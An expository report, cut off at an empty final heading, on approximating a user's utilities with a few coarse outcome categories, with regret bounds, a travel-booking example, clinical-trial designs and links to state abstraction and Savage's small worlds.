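# Specifying a User's Utilities by Coarse Outcome Categories

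## States, outcome categories and utilities

Coarse outcome categories are a way of telling a learning agent what its user wants. The designer sorts all possible outcomes into a handful of categories and gives each category a number, its utility. The agent learns how its actions change the probability of each category and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. These utilities only approximate the user's preferences, because every outcome in a category gets the same utility even if the user prefers some to others. The approximation does little harm when the user is nearly indifferent between the outcomes in a category.

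No single paper seems to have introduced the method. Its parts come from decision theory, automated planning and causal modelling, and an early statement of the approximation dates from 1955.

### Expected utility and the standard gamble

A *state* here is a full description of how things turn out, in every respect the user might care about. For a trip, that includes the arrival time, the fare, the seat, what happened to the suitcase and whatever the traveller missed by being late. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) use "chronicle" for much the same thing, a complete specification of the world over time, since a user can care about what happens along the way as well as the final result.

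A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The world is uncertain, so a policy settles only how probable each state is. Write $u(s)$ for the user's *true utility* for state $s$, and $P(s \mid \pi)$ for the probability of $s$ under policy $\pi$. The expected utility of the policy is then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\, u(s),$$

and an agent that acts for the user should choose the policy with the highest value.

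Utilities come from choices between gambles. The section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the usual argument, which starts from six axioms. Among other things, they require that the user can compare any two outcomes, has no circular preferences, and prefers a larger chance of the better outcome to a smaller one. Anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function whose expectation matches their preferences, and the proof also gives a way to measure it, called the *standard gamble*. For any state $s$ between the best and the worst, the user chooses between $s$ for certain and a lottery that yields the best state with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. The user takes the lottery at $p = 1$ and $s$ at $p = 0$, and the utility of $s$ is the probability in between at which the preference flips.

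Suppose a traveller finds arriving 65 minutes late exactly as good as a lottery with a 65% chance of the best possible trip and a 35% chance of the worst. Arriving 65 minutes late then has a utility of 0.65. Defining utility this way also explains why the agent should average utilities rather than, for example, consider only the most likely state. If each state in a gamble is replaced by its equivalent lottery between best and worst, the whole gamble becomes one lottery between best and worst, in which the chance of the best is the expected utility. A policy with an expected utility of 0.8 is as good, to this user, as an 80% chance of the best state and a 20% chance of the worst.

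Health systems in several countries use numbers of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the quality-adjusted life year, which gives a year of healthy life a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, uses lotteries between these two outcomes to set the utilities of other conditions, and allows negative utilities for conditions worse than death.

True utility here runs from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. These endpoints are a convention, because multiplying every utility by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ changes each policy's expected utility to $a \cdot EU(\pi) + b$, which leaves the ranking of policies the same. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities do matter, so other transformations can change choices. For example, if a state has utility 0.5, the user is indifferent between it and an even chance of the best or worst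 state. Squaring all the utilities lowers the state to 0.25 but leaves the gamble at 0.5, so an agent using the squared utilities would choose the gamble even over a state the user slightly prefers to it.

People do not always satisfy the axioms. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Changing this shared outcome cannot change which option has the higher expected utility, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. For people who choose this way, "true utility" is an idealisation even before outcomes are grouped into coarse categories.

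### The method in four steps

1. The designer picks an *outcome variable* to summarise states. Each of its values is one *outcome category*: the set of all states that share that value.
2. The designer gives each category a *coarse utility*, one number that applies to every state in it. Viewed as a function of the state, the result is piecewise constant: flat within each category, with jumps at the boundaries.
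3. The agent learns how its actions change the probabilities of the categories.
4. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected coarse utility.

With categories $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and coarse utilities $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the quantity in the last step is

$$\widehat{EU}(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k \mid \pi)\, c_k.$$

The first two steps carry information about the user, and the last two about the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds the same division into a general model. In this model, a designer has a true reward function too complex to write down and gives the agent a proxy for it. The agent maximises the proxy's expected value, given what it has learned about its environment. Given the true reward function, the proxy provides no further information about the environment. A coarse utility function is a very short proxy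 of this kind.

The designer's half and the learning half can each fail even if the other succeeds. The designer's outcome variable has to correspond to something the agent can identify. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers agents whose utility attaches to a variable in a model they learn, and notes that the designer's description may not match any variable in the learned model. Learning can also fail. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent that is unsure how its actions affect the world, acts, observes part of the result and revises its beliefs. They find that the agent can settle permanently on a false model if the action that looks best under that model only produces evidence consistent with it. For example, a booking agent convinced that one airport always causes missed connections would never book through it, and so might never discover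 its mistake, even if its utilities were perfect.

Some clinical trials already follow all four steps. *BAR12*, a design for early trials of cell therapies, records whether each patient had toxicity and whether they had a response, which makes four joint categories. Response without toxicity gets a utility of 100, toxicity without response gets 0, and the other two get elicited values strictly in between. As data come in, the trial updates its estimate of how the dose changes the four probabilities. The optimal dose is the one with the highest expected utility, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about those probabilities. The utilities do not distinguish strong responses from weak ones. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* takes the utilities for such trials from clinicians and bases them on von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the formal theory of expected utility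 behind the standard gamble.

One variant assigns separate utilities to toxicity and efficacy and adds them, as the causal diagrams in *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials* show. This requires fewer numbers than assigning a utility to each joint category of toxicity and efficacy, but unlike that approach, it assumes that a response is worth as much to a patient who suffers toxicity as to one who does not.

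### Utility on a single outcome variable

Causal models provide a compact way to formalize the method. A causal model describes the world using variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An action is an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value, and the remaining equations determine what follows.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a single variable, $O$, for the outcome, and a function that gives each value of $O$ a utility between 0 and 1. They also add a default utility to define when an action harms someone, which the method here does not use. An action usually affects many variables that matter to a person, and they combine all of these into $O$ so that they can ask what caused the outcome as a whole without asking how one part of it caused another.

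In their example of an autonomous car, the outcome variable $O$ has only three values. Bob's car comes upon a stationary vehicle too close for him to react, and steers into the safety fence. $O$ is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he suffers the injury from the fence, and 0 if he suffers the potentially worse injury from hitting the other vehicle. These values cover everything that could happen to Bob. In Beckers and colleagues' formalism, the value of $O$ determines the utility, so the three numbers don't approximate any finer utility. The coarse-category method uses the same structure, but with the explicit acknowledgment that the user has finer preferences.

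Packaging the user's concerns into a single outcome variable also limits what the user's utility can depend on. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a related causal account, utility depends on the action, the context and the outcome variables together. That model can directly represent a user who minds *how* the agent got a result, for instance by lying to an airline. With a single outcome variable, the designer has to build the lie into the categories. Ten yes-or-no concerns already have 1,024 joint values, so a designer who wants to specify only three utilities has to merge those values into three categories.

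### Earlier statements of the approximation

The economist Herbert Simon gave the clearest early statement of this approach in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He proposed simplifying choice by letting the pay-off of every outcome take one of only two or three values, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, or win, draw and lose. In his example, a man selling a house counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory, even though he would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection is that even if a richer pay-off function exists, the simple one "might be a satisfactory approximation" to it, for example when extra money adds less and less utility. The true curve is then nearly flat above the threshold, so a step function fits it well.

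Simon also anticipated the division of labour in the four steps. He observed that the pay-offs may be known in advance while the link from actions to outcomes still has to be discovered, and that coarse pay-offs make this less work because the chooser need only investigate actions that might lead to a satisfactory outcome. In the two chess positions he tried, there were about $10^{24}$ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, but a search for clearly won positions needed to consider fewer than 100. This is a rough estimate from one man's experiment in chess, but it shows that coarse values can save work for the agent as well as the designer.

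Classical planning programs routinely used two categories. A goal such as "the parcel is at the depot" divides all chronicles into those where it holds at the end and those where it does not. Haddawy and Hanks show that maximising the probability of the goal is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if the user's utility is a two-valued step function. They also found that 55 of the 67 planning-algorithm papers they examined from 1990s conferences defined success in this all-or-nothing way. They objected that this definition cannot express "by noon, though slightly late is acceptable". *Utility-Directed Planning* addresses this with soft deadlines, where a goal keeps its full value until the deadline and then loses value. Adding a third category is a cruder solution, but it needs only one more number.

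*IncVNM* (2026), a recommender system, approximates the user's utility by straight lines between breakpoints instead of a step function. The approximation is exact at each breakpoint, but errors between breakpoints can still reverse the ranking of two risky options.

### A travel-booking agent

Take an agent that books trips, and suppose for now that its user cares only about the delay on arrival. The outcome variable has three values.

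| Outcome category | Delay | True utility | Coarse utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | up to 10 minutes | falls from 1.00 to 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Late | over 10 and up to 120 minutes | falls in a straight line from 0.80 to 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Not arrived | anything later, or never | falls from 0.10 to 0 | 0.05 |

The utility drops from 0.95 to 0.80 at ten minutes because of a missed connection. Past two hours the trip has little value left, so the designer puts very late arrivals in the same category as not arriving. Each coarse utility is the midpoint of the true utilities in its category, which minimizes the largest possible error from using one number for the whole category.

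Suppose the agent is comparing two bookings. The flight arrives on time with probability 0.70, arrives late with probability 0.25, and counts as not arrived with probability 0.05. The train is equally likely to arrive on time or late. The flight has expected utility $0.70 \times 0.975 + 0.25 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.8475$ and the train has $0.50 \times 0.975 + 0.50 \times 0.65 = 0.8125$, so the agent books the flight.

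Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, the only feature of the three coarse utilities that affects any choice is how far up "late" sits between the other two, here about 65% of the way. Considerable error in this position would not change the booking above, since the flight remains the better choice as long as "late" is worth less than 0.79 and the other numbers are fixed. *Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* makes a similar point about dose-finding trials, that slight changes in the utilities are unlikely to alter the conclusion much if the order of the outcomes stays the same. A larger change can reverse the choice even if the order stays the same. For example, a traveller who put "late" at 0.85 would rank the three categories in the same order but prefer the train.

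### Coarse utilities and detailed predictions

The booking agent can still reason in more detail than the three categories. It can predict delays to the minute, follow the weather, and know how long the walk between two gates takes. It then adds up the probabilities of all delays between 10 and 120 minutes to get the probability of "late". It often needs the detail to estimate that probability, since a few minutes' delay on the first flight may determine whether the traveller makes the second.

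*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) coarsens the world model and leaves the utilities unchanged. It merges values of a cause, or values of an effect, when doing so does not lower the best expected utility the agent can reach. Liu and Shenoy's *A Theory of Coarse Utility* (1995) coarsens gambles instead. In its account of how people cope with complex choices, a lottery over ten equally likely prizes from $0 to $900 becomes something like "a 70% chance of $300, otherwise nothing", and the lottery's value is that of the best such simplification.

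Coarse utilities leave out information that detailed predictions cannot restore. For example, the agent may correctly predict with certainty that one trip will arrive 15 minutes late and another 115 minutes late. Both trips still score 0.65, so the agent will choose between them using its tie-breaking rule, although the user's true utilities are about 0.79 and 0.51.

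## How much a coarse utility function can cost the user

If the booking agent breaks the tie between a 15-minute delay and a 115-minute delay by choosing the longer one, its user loses about 0.27 in true utility. This loss is called *regret*, the expected true utility of the best available policy minus that of the policy the agent chose. A regret of 0.27 is as bad for the user as moving 27 percentage points of probability from the best possible trip to the worst.

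### The regret bound

Write $\hat u(s)$ for the coarse utility of state $s$, which is $c_k$ for every state in category $C_k$. Suppose that $\hat u(s)$ and $u(s)$ differ by at most $e$ in every *reachable state*, meaning every state that some available policy can bring about. The expected coarse utility and expected true utility of a policy $\pi$ use the same probabilities, so they can't differ by more than $e$ either:

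$$\left|\widehat{EU}(\pi) - EU(\pi)\right| = \left|\sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\,\bigl(\hat u(s) - u(s)\bigr)\right| \le \sum_s P(s \mid \pi)\, e = e.$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest expected true utility and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest expected coarse utility, which the agent chooses. Then

$$\begin{aligned} EU(\pi^*) &\le \widehat{EU}(\pi^*) + e \\ &\le \widehat{EU}(\hat\pi) + e \\ &\le EU(\hat\pi) + 2e. \end{aligned}$$

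The first and third lines apply the inequality above to each policy. The second line holds because no policy has a higher expected coarse utility than $\hat\pi$. Regret is therefore at most $2e$. The factor of 2 appears because the coarse utilities can undervalue the best policy by $e$ and overvalue the chosen one by $e$.

A *category range* is the highest true utility in a category minus the lowest. If each coarse utility is the midpoint of its category, $e$ is half of the largest category range, so the bound $2e$ equals that range. The booking agent's categories have ranges of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, so its regret is at most 0.30, however many trips it can choose from and whatever their probabilities.

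Unreachable states don't count towards the bound. If no available booking could arrive between 65 and 120 minutes late, the true utilities in the "late" category would range only from 0.65 to 0.80. A designer who knew this could move the coarse utility to the new midpoint, 0.725, which would halve the bound to 0.15.

The same reasoning applies to any choice based on approximate scores. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software agents that choose which of several machine-learning programs to run. The paper proves that choosing by scores within $\varepsilon$ of the true values loses at most $2\varepsilon$, and loses nothing if the best candidate beats the second best by more than $2\varepsilon$. The booking agent will therefore choose the best trip whenever that trip is more than 0.30 better than every alternative.

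### When the worst case happens

The bound is tight, meaning that some choices reach it. Suppose one plan is certain to arrive just over 10 minutes late and another 120 minutes late. Both have a coarse utility of 0.65, but their true utilities are almost 0.80 and exactly 0.50. An agent that picks the second plan has a regret of almost 0.30.

A better tie-breaking rule would not remove the problem. If the second plan had a 1% chance of arriving on time and a 99% chance of arriving 120 minutes late, its expected coarse utility would be 0.653. The agent would strictly prefer it, with a regret of about 0.295. As the 1% shrinks toward zero, the regret approaches 0.30.

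Changing the coarse utility of "late" does not help with the original pair of plans, since both would still get the same number, and it can make other choices worse. If the designer set "late" at 0.80, the top of its range, the agent would prefer a certain 120-minute delay to a plan with an 81% chance of arriving exactly on schedule and a 19% chance of arriving just over two hours late, because the second plan's coarse value is 0.799. The second plan's true value is about 0.83 and the certain delay's is 0.50, so the regret is about 0.33. Midpoints give the lowest worst-case regret, but a designer who knows which delays are likely may do better on average with other values.

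The worst case requires an unusual pair of plans, both nearly certain to lead to outcomes in the widest category, but at opposite ends of it. Most real plans spread their probability over several categories, so a check that uses those probabilities can be much less pessimistic.

### Checking a single choice

Let $h_k$ be the *half-range* of category $C_k$, which is half its category range. With midpoint values, no state in $C_k$ has a true utility more than $h_k$ from its coarse utility. The error in a plan's expected utility is then at most the sum of these half-ranges, each weighted by the plan's probability of landing in that category. If plan B has a higher coarse value than plan A, B is certainly better for the user when

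$$\widehat{EU}(B) - \widehat{EU}(A) > \sum_k \bigl[P(C_k \mid A) + P(C_k \mid B)\bigr]\, h_k.$$

Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of not arriving. Plan B has a 60% chance of arriving on time and a 40% chance of arriving late. Plan A's coarse value is 0.790 and plan B's is 0.845, so B is ahead by 0.055.

| Outcome category | Half-range | Plan A | Plan B | Possible error |
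|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.025 | 80% | 60% | 1.40 × 0.025 = 0.035 |
| Late | 0.150 | 0% | 40% | 0.40 × 0.150 = 0.060 |
| Not arrived | 0.050 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 × 0.050 = 0.010 |
| Total | | | | 0.105 |

The possible error is larger than the gap, so the test does not guarantee that B is better, though B may still be the right choice. A would be better only if its outcomes fell near the top of their categories and B's fell near the bottom. In the most extreme case, A is worth 0.82 and B is worth 0.77.

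Finer categories can settle the question. Splitting "late" at 65 minutes, where the true utility is 0.65, gives the shorter delays a coarse utility of 0.725 and the longer ones 0.575, each with a half-range of 0.075. If all of B's delays are short, B's coarse value rises to 0.875 and the gap to 0.085. The possible error falls to $0.035 + 0.40 \times 0.075 + 0.010 = 0.075$, so the test certifies B. If all of B's delays are long, the gap shrinks to 0.025 while the possible error is still 0.075, so the choice remains open.

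The earlier choice between the flight and the train also fails the test. The flight leads by 0.035, but the possible error is 0.145, mostly because the two bookings' probabilities of arriving late add up to 0.75. The agent was right to book the flight given its three categories, but the user might still prefer the train.

The test adds the two plans' probabilities of being late, without cancelling the part they share, because one plan's late arrivals might all be 15 minutes late and the other's 115 minutes late. The shared part would cancel if both plans spread their late arrivals over the same delays in the same proportions.

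When both plans are certain to land in the widest category, the possible error is twice that category's half-range, which equals the general bound of 0.30. With more typical plans, a wide category matters little if neither plan is likely to land in it. For example, if each plan had a 5% chance of arriving late, "late" would add only 0.015 to the possible error. To run the test, the agent needs each category's half-range as well as its coarse utility, so the designer has to estimate the utilities of the best and worst states in each.

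### Wrong probabilities and imperfect search

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probability of each category and finds the policy with the highest coarse value. Real agents have to estimate the probabilities and may overlook good policies. Both estimation errors and overlooked policies add to the regret.

Let $\delta$ be the largest *total variation distance* between the estimated and actual category probabilities under any policy. This is the largest error in the probability of any group of categories. Let $R$ be the highest coarse utility minus the lowest, which is 0.925 for the booking agent. The most damaging error of size $\delta$ moves that much probability between the worst category and the best, so it changes a policy's expected coarse utility by at most $\delta R$. Finally, suppose the agent's search stops at a policy whose estimated coarse value is within $\eta$ of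 the highest. Repeating the three lines of the original argument with these errors gives

$$\text{regret} \le 2e + 2\delta R + \eta.$$

If the booking agent's probabilities were off by up to 0.05 and its search by up to 0.01, the bound would rise from 0.30 to about 0.40. Small errors can also undo a certification. Plan B passed the test by 0.010 after the split, and an error of $\delta$ in both plans' probabilities can shift the comparison by $2\delta R$, so the certification stands only if the probabilities are accurate to about half a percentage point.

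Predicting a long process in stages makes this accuracy harder to achieve. Lee and colleagues show that if each stage has a total variation error of at most $\varepsilon$, a prediction over $H$ stages can be off by up to $H\varepsilon$. An agent that predicted a journey in four stages, with an error of up to 0.02 in each, could therefore misjudge the probability of "late" by up to 0.08.

They also give an example in which a model ranks two programs wrongly because most of what it learned to predict was irrelevant. Running either program produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, but each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 for the first program and 0.9 for the second. The model is too simple to treat the bits separately, so for each program it fits one rate to all eleven. The best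 fit is about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the model always picks the worse one, with a regret of 0.5. The same model, fitted only to the success bit, picks the better program. An agent with coarse utilities could make a similar mistake if its training rewarded it equally for predicting everything about a trip, since only the category probabilities enter $\delta$.

More data usually reduces $\delta$, and more computation usually reduces $\eta$. Neither changes $2e$, which depends only on the designer's categories and numbers. A similar term appears in the analysis of *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which samples several texts from a language model and picks the one with the highest average utility when compared with the others. The utility might measure how closely two texts agree in meaning. Ideally, each text would be compared with texts that people would write.

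Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, bound how much worse the chosen text can be than the ideal one. One part of the bound comes from the limited number of samples, and halving that part takes four times as many. Another part comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and people's. In a general form of the result, this part is twice the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

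They also consider using a proxy for the true utility function. They assume that each text has an embedding, a numerical vector, and that the utility of comparing two texts is the inner product of their vectors. If the proxy's vectors have $d$ dimensions and are off by at most $\alpha_{\text{err}}$, the bound grows by $2d\alpha_{\text{err}}$, no matter how many samples or training examples the system uses. Their proof actually gives a smaller term with no factor of $d$, which is the sum of the errors in the ideal text's vector and the chosen text's vector. These two errors correspond to the two errors of $e$ in the argument for coarse utilities.

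### Utility earned at every step

In many planning problems, utility accumulates over time. For example, an agent might book a commuter's journey every day, and each day's arrival would have its own utility. The planning literature uses "state" for the condition of the world at one moment. This report uses *situation* instead, since "state" already has another meaning here.

Planners usually *discount* later utility, so that utility earned $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as utility earned now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If the coarse utility of each reachable situation is within $e$ of its true utility, the error in a policy's expected total is at most

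$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same argument as before then limits regret to $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With the booking agent's categories and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit is $0.30/0.05 = 6$. The largest possible total has grown in the same proportion, to $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so the limit is still 30% of the maximum. An agent that chose a 120-minute delay over an 11-minute one every day would come close to this limit.

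However, expressing the bound as a percentage of the maximum can make it look more reassuring than it is. If the best policy earned 17 and careless booking earned 13, a guarantee of losing no more than 6 would not rule out careless booking.

Errors in predicting the next situation can do more harm than errors in utility. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the largest possible error in a policy's value when the model makes both kinds of mistake. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an error of 0.1 in the utility of every situation can change a policy's value by 2. If the utilities are right but the model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next situation at each step, the value can be off by about 9.7. The simulation lemma, the older bound that the paper improves on, allows an error of 19. Regret can be up to twice the error in a policy's value, so its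 limits in the two cases are 4 and about 19.5, out of a maximum of 20.

Their worst-case example has two situations. The agent starts in one worth 1 at every step and in reality stays there forever. The mistaken model gives the agent a 5% chance at each step of slipping into the other, which is worth nothing and has no way out. Under this model, the agent has less than an even chance of still being in the good situation after 14 steps. One wrongly predicted slip removes all later utility from the prediction, while a wrong utility affects only the step where it occurs.

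### Merging the agent's world model

Coarse utilities leave the agent's predictions as detailed as before. *Approximate state abstraction* goes further by merging similar situations in the agent's model of the world, which makes planning faster. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier proposed an early method of this kind for finding approximately optimal plans.

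Merging situations in the world model can harm the user more than merging their utilities, for two reasons. First, the agent has to act the same way in every situation it has merged. A booking agent that merged 20-minute and 60-minute layovers would have to treat both travellers alike, even if only one had time to make the connection. Second, the merged model predicts what happens next by averaging over the merged situations, and errors in those predictions can build up from step to step.

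Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on the loss for several ways of merging. One of them compares *action values*. The value of an action in a situation is the expected discounted total from taking that action and then acting optimally. If two situations are merged only when the values of every action differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the agent loses at most

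$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that each action value in the merged model is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true one. By the same two-error argument as for coarse utilities, the best action in the merged model falls short of the truly best action by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent can lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

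The second way merges situations if every action earns nearly the same utility in both and leads to each merged group with nearly the same probability. If both differences are at most $\varepsilon$, the original paper limits the loss to $2\varepsilon(1+\gamma(|S|-1))/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|S|$ is the number of original situations. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that other researchers found a mistake in the proof and improved the bound. The corrected version, which *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) also gives, is

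$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(N-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of merged groups. The number of groups matters because a small error in the probability of reaching each one can add up to a large error overall.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the largest possible total is 20, so a bound of 20 or more guarantees nothing. The three bounds reach 20 at very different levels of error.

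| What the designer merges | Largest loss when $\gamma = 0.95$ | Error at which the bound guarantees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities only | $40e$ | 0.5 |
| Situations with similar action values | $800\varepsilon$ | 0.025 |
| Situations with similar utilities and transitions, in 10 groups | $7640\varepsilon$ | about 0.0026 |

The errors in the table are on different scales. The error $e$ is half the difference between the best and worst utility in a category, on a scale from 0 to 1, while action values run from 0 to 20. Converting the errors to a common scale makes the contrast between the first two rows larger, since an error of 0.025 is about 0.1% of a 20-point scale.

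These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be far smaller. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) gives a small example in which merging two situations makes the agent choose a worthless action and lose $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is well below the limit for merging by utilities and transitions.

Abel and colleagues also measured the loss in five small simulated problems with $\gamma = 0.95$. They solved each problem exactly, merged situations with similar action values and compared the results. In one problem, an agent on a grid 10 rows high and 4 columns wide earned utility only by reaching the top. All the cells in a row had the same action values, so merging each row reduced 40 situations to 10 without any loss of utility.

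In another problem, an agent drove a taxi to deliver passengers. Merging situations caused no loss at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, where the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 out of 20. With slightly coarser merging, performance collapsed, which Abel and colleagues attribute to the agent losing information it needed to complete any delivery. In a randomly generated problem with 100 situations, the loss grew smoothly because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

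## When a category can be valued by its average

Narrow categories limit regret whatever the agent does. A wide category can also be harmless if the agent's choices do not affect the average utility of the states in that category. The designer can then use that average as the category's coarse utility, and the agent will rank policies exactly as it would using the true utilities.

### The same average under every policy

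Suppose all the trains into a city share one slow stretch of track, which causes every late arrival. Whichever train the agent books, a late arrival is equally likely to be just over 10 minutes late, with a true utility of about 0.80, or 120 minutes late, with a true utility of 0.50. The average utility of the "late" category is therefore about 0.65 for every train, even though these delays are the category's two extremes.

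If a train arrives on time half the time and we treat every on-time arrival as worth 0.975, counting the two delays separately gives an expected utility of $0.50 \times 0.975 + 0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.8125$. The earlier coarse calculation for such a train, which used 0.65 for "late", also gave 0.8125.

The general argument splits the probability of a state into the probability of its category and the *within-category distribution*, which is how likely each state is given that the category occurs. Write $m_k(\pi)$ for the average true utility in category $C_k$ under policy $\pi$. Then

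$$\begin{aligned} EU(\pi) &= \sum_k P(C_k \mid \pi) \sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid C_k, \pi)\, u(s) \\ &= \sum_k P(C_k \mid \pi)\, m_k(\pi). \end{aligned}$$

If $m_k(\pi)$ has the same value $m_k$ under every available policy that can lead to $C_k$, the designer can set $c_k = m_k$. The last line then equals the expected coarse utility, so the categories cause no regret.

Only the averages have to match. A train whose delays are always 65 minutes also has an average of 0.65, so the agent could compare it correctly with the others.

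The condition can fail in the clinical trials described earlier. If higher doses produced stronger responses without toxicity, BAR12 would undervalue those doses, since its utilities don't depend on the strength of a response.

If the condition holds only approximately, with every average within $d$ of its coarse utility, the argument for the regret bound limits regret to $2d$. An average cannot lie outside its category's range, so $d$ is never larger than the error $e$ in that bound. Narrow categories also make the averages more stable. Moving 10% of the probability within "late" from some delays to others changes that category's average by at most 10% of its range, or 0.03.

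### Partition invariance

Expected utility theory permits this kind of grouping because it is *partition invariant*, which means that the value of an action does not depend on how finely the decision-maker divides up its results. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, attributes this property to the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. For an action $A$ and any set of events $E_1, E_2, \dots$ of which exactly one must occur, the rule is

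$$V(A) = \sum_i P(E_i \mid A)\, V(A \text{ and } E_i).$$

The value on the right depends on both the action and the event, so being late by coach can have a different value from being late by train. The coarse-category method uses one number for "late" whatever the agent booked, so it also requires the value of being late to be the same for every action.

Joyce also argues that a decision-maker should assess each value on the supposition that they perform the action. Under Jeffrey's original rule, this means treating the action as evidence about what will happen, while under causal decision theory, which Joyce favours, it means considering what the action would cause.

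For the booking agent, the relevant average is the average delay that would result from booking the coach, which can differ from the average in past records. Suppose travellers in the past mostly took coaches when snow had stopped the trains. Late coaches in the records would then have long delays, even if a coach booked on a clear day would have a short one.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage worried about whether the outcomes in an ordinary decision are ever final. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls a simplified decision a *small world* and contrasts it with the *grand world*, which includes everything the person might care about. In the extreme case, a person would make only one decision, about how to live.

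In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these small-world outcomes is a gamble in the grand world, even though it looks certain, just as "late" is a gamble over different delays. The convertible is fragile and suits Jones only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. Sickness in the family could make him need the money, and inflation could make him glad to have spent it.

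Savage's solution is to value each small-world outcome at its expected utility in the grand world. This works only if the circumstances that determine which outcome a person gets do not also change how much that outcome is worth. Suppose a traveller can win a day's hire of a convertible, worth 0.9 in dry weather and 0.3 in rain, and winning nothing is worth 0. With a 50% chance of rain, the hire is worth 0.6 on average. A ticket that wins the hire only in dry weather is worth $0.50 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, but an agent that valued every hire at 0.6 would value the ticket at $0.50 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. The ticket changes the distribution of outcomes within the "hire" category by excluding rainy days.

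The traveller's choices might not reveal this mistake. The dry-weather ticket is worth 0.45 and the rainy-day ticket is worth 0.15, so the choices look like those of someone who values the hire at 0.6 and thinks dry weather has a 75% chance. Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if preferences in it satisfy his axioms, and a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world. He proves that the average utilities always fit the choices in a pseudo-microcosm, but the probabilities that fit those choices can be wrong. An agent that combined the average utilities with accurate weather forecasts could therefore choose badly even though the traveller's choices were consistent.

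A lottery drum avoids the problem, because the numbers drawn normally affect a person's life only through the prize. Savage thought it unlikely that a pseudo-microcosm would fool anyone, but admitted he could not find a practical test that avoided "taking the grand world much too seriously".

Binmore (2017) points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage's test for a small world was whether it is always feasible to look before you leap. A designer who cannot foresee the ways a trip might be late cannot calculate the average utility of "late" from them, and can only estimate it from experience.

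Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, starts from the small decision instead of deriving it from a grand one. In his model, people suspect that their descriptions leave something out, so they value an action that seems to guarantee an outcome, such as arriving on time, closer to a neutral point than they value the outcome itself. If a traveller's neutral point is 0.5 and their trust in the description is 0.9, an action that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 0.975 is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.475 = 0.9275$. If trust is the same for every category, this adjustment doesn't change the ranking of plans, so it cannot correct an average that is too high for one plan and too low for another.

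Treating outcomes as if they were certain raises another difficulty in Savage's theory, which assumes that for every outcome, some action would produce it in all circumstances. In his example of a cook with five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten, some action would have to yield a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Likewise, some booking would have to get the traveller there on time even when the airport is closed.

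*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) shows that problems with finitely many events, actions and outcomes need only two such constant actions, one better than the other. An action ranked between them gets its utility from a gamble between the two, much as in the standard gamble. That utility covers the whole action, including any variation within its outcome categories.

### Utilities that need no finest level

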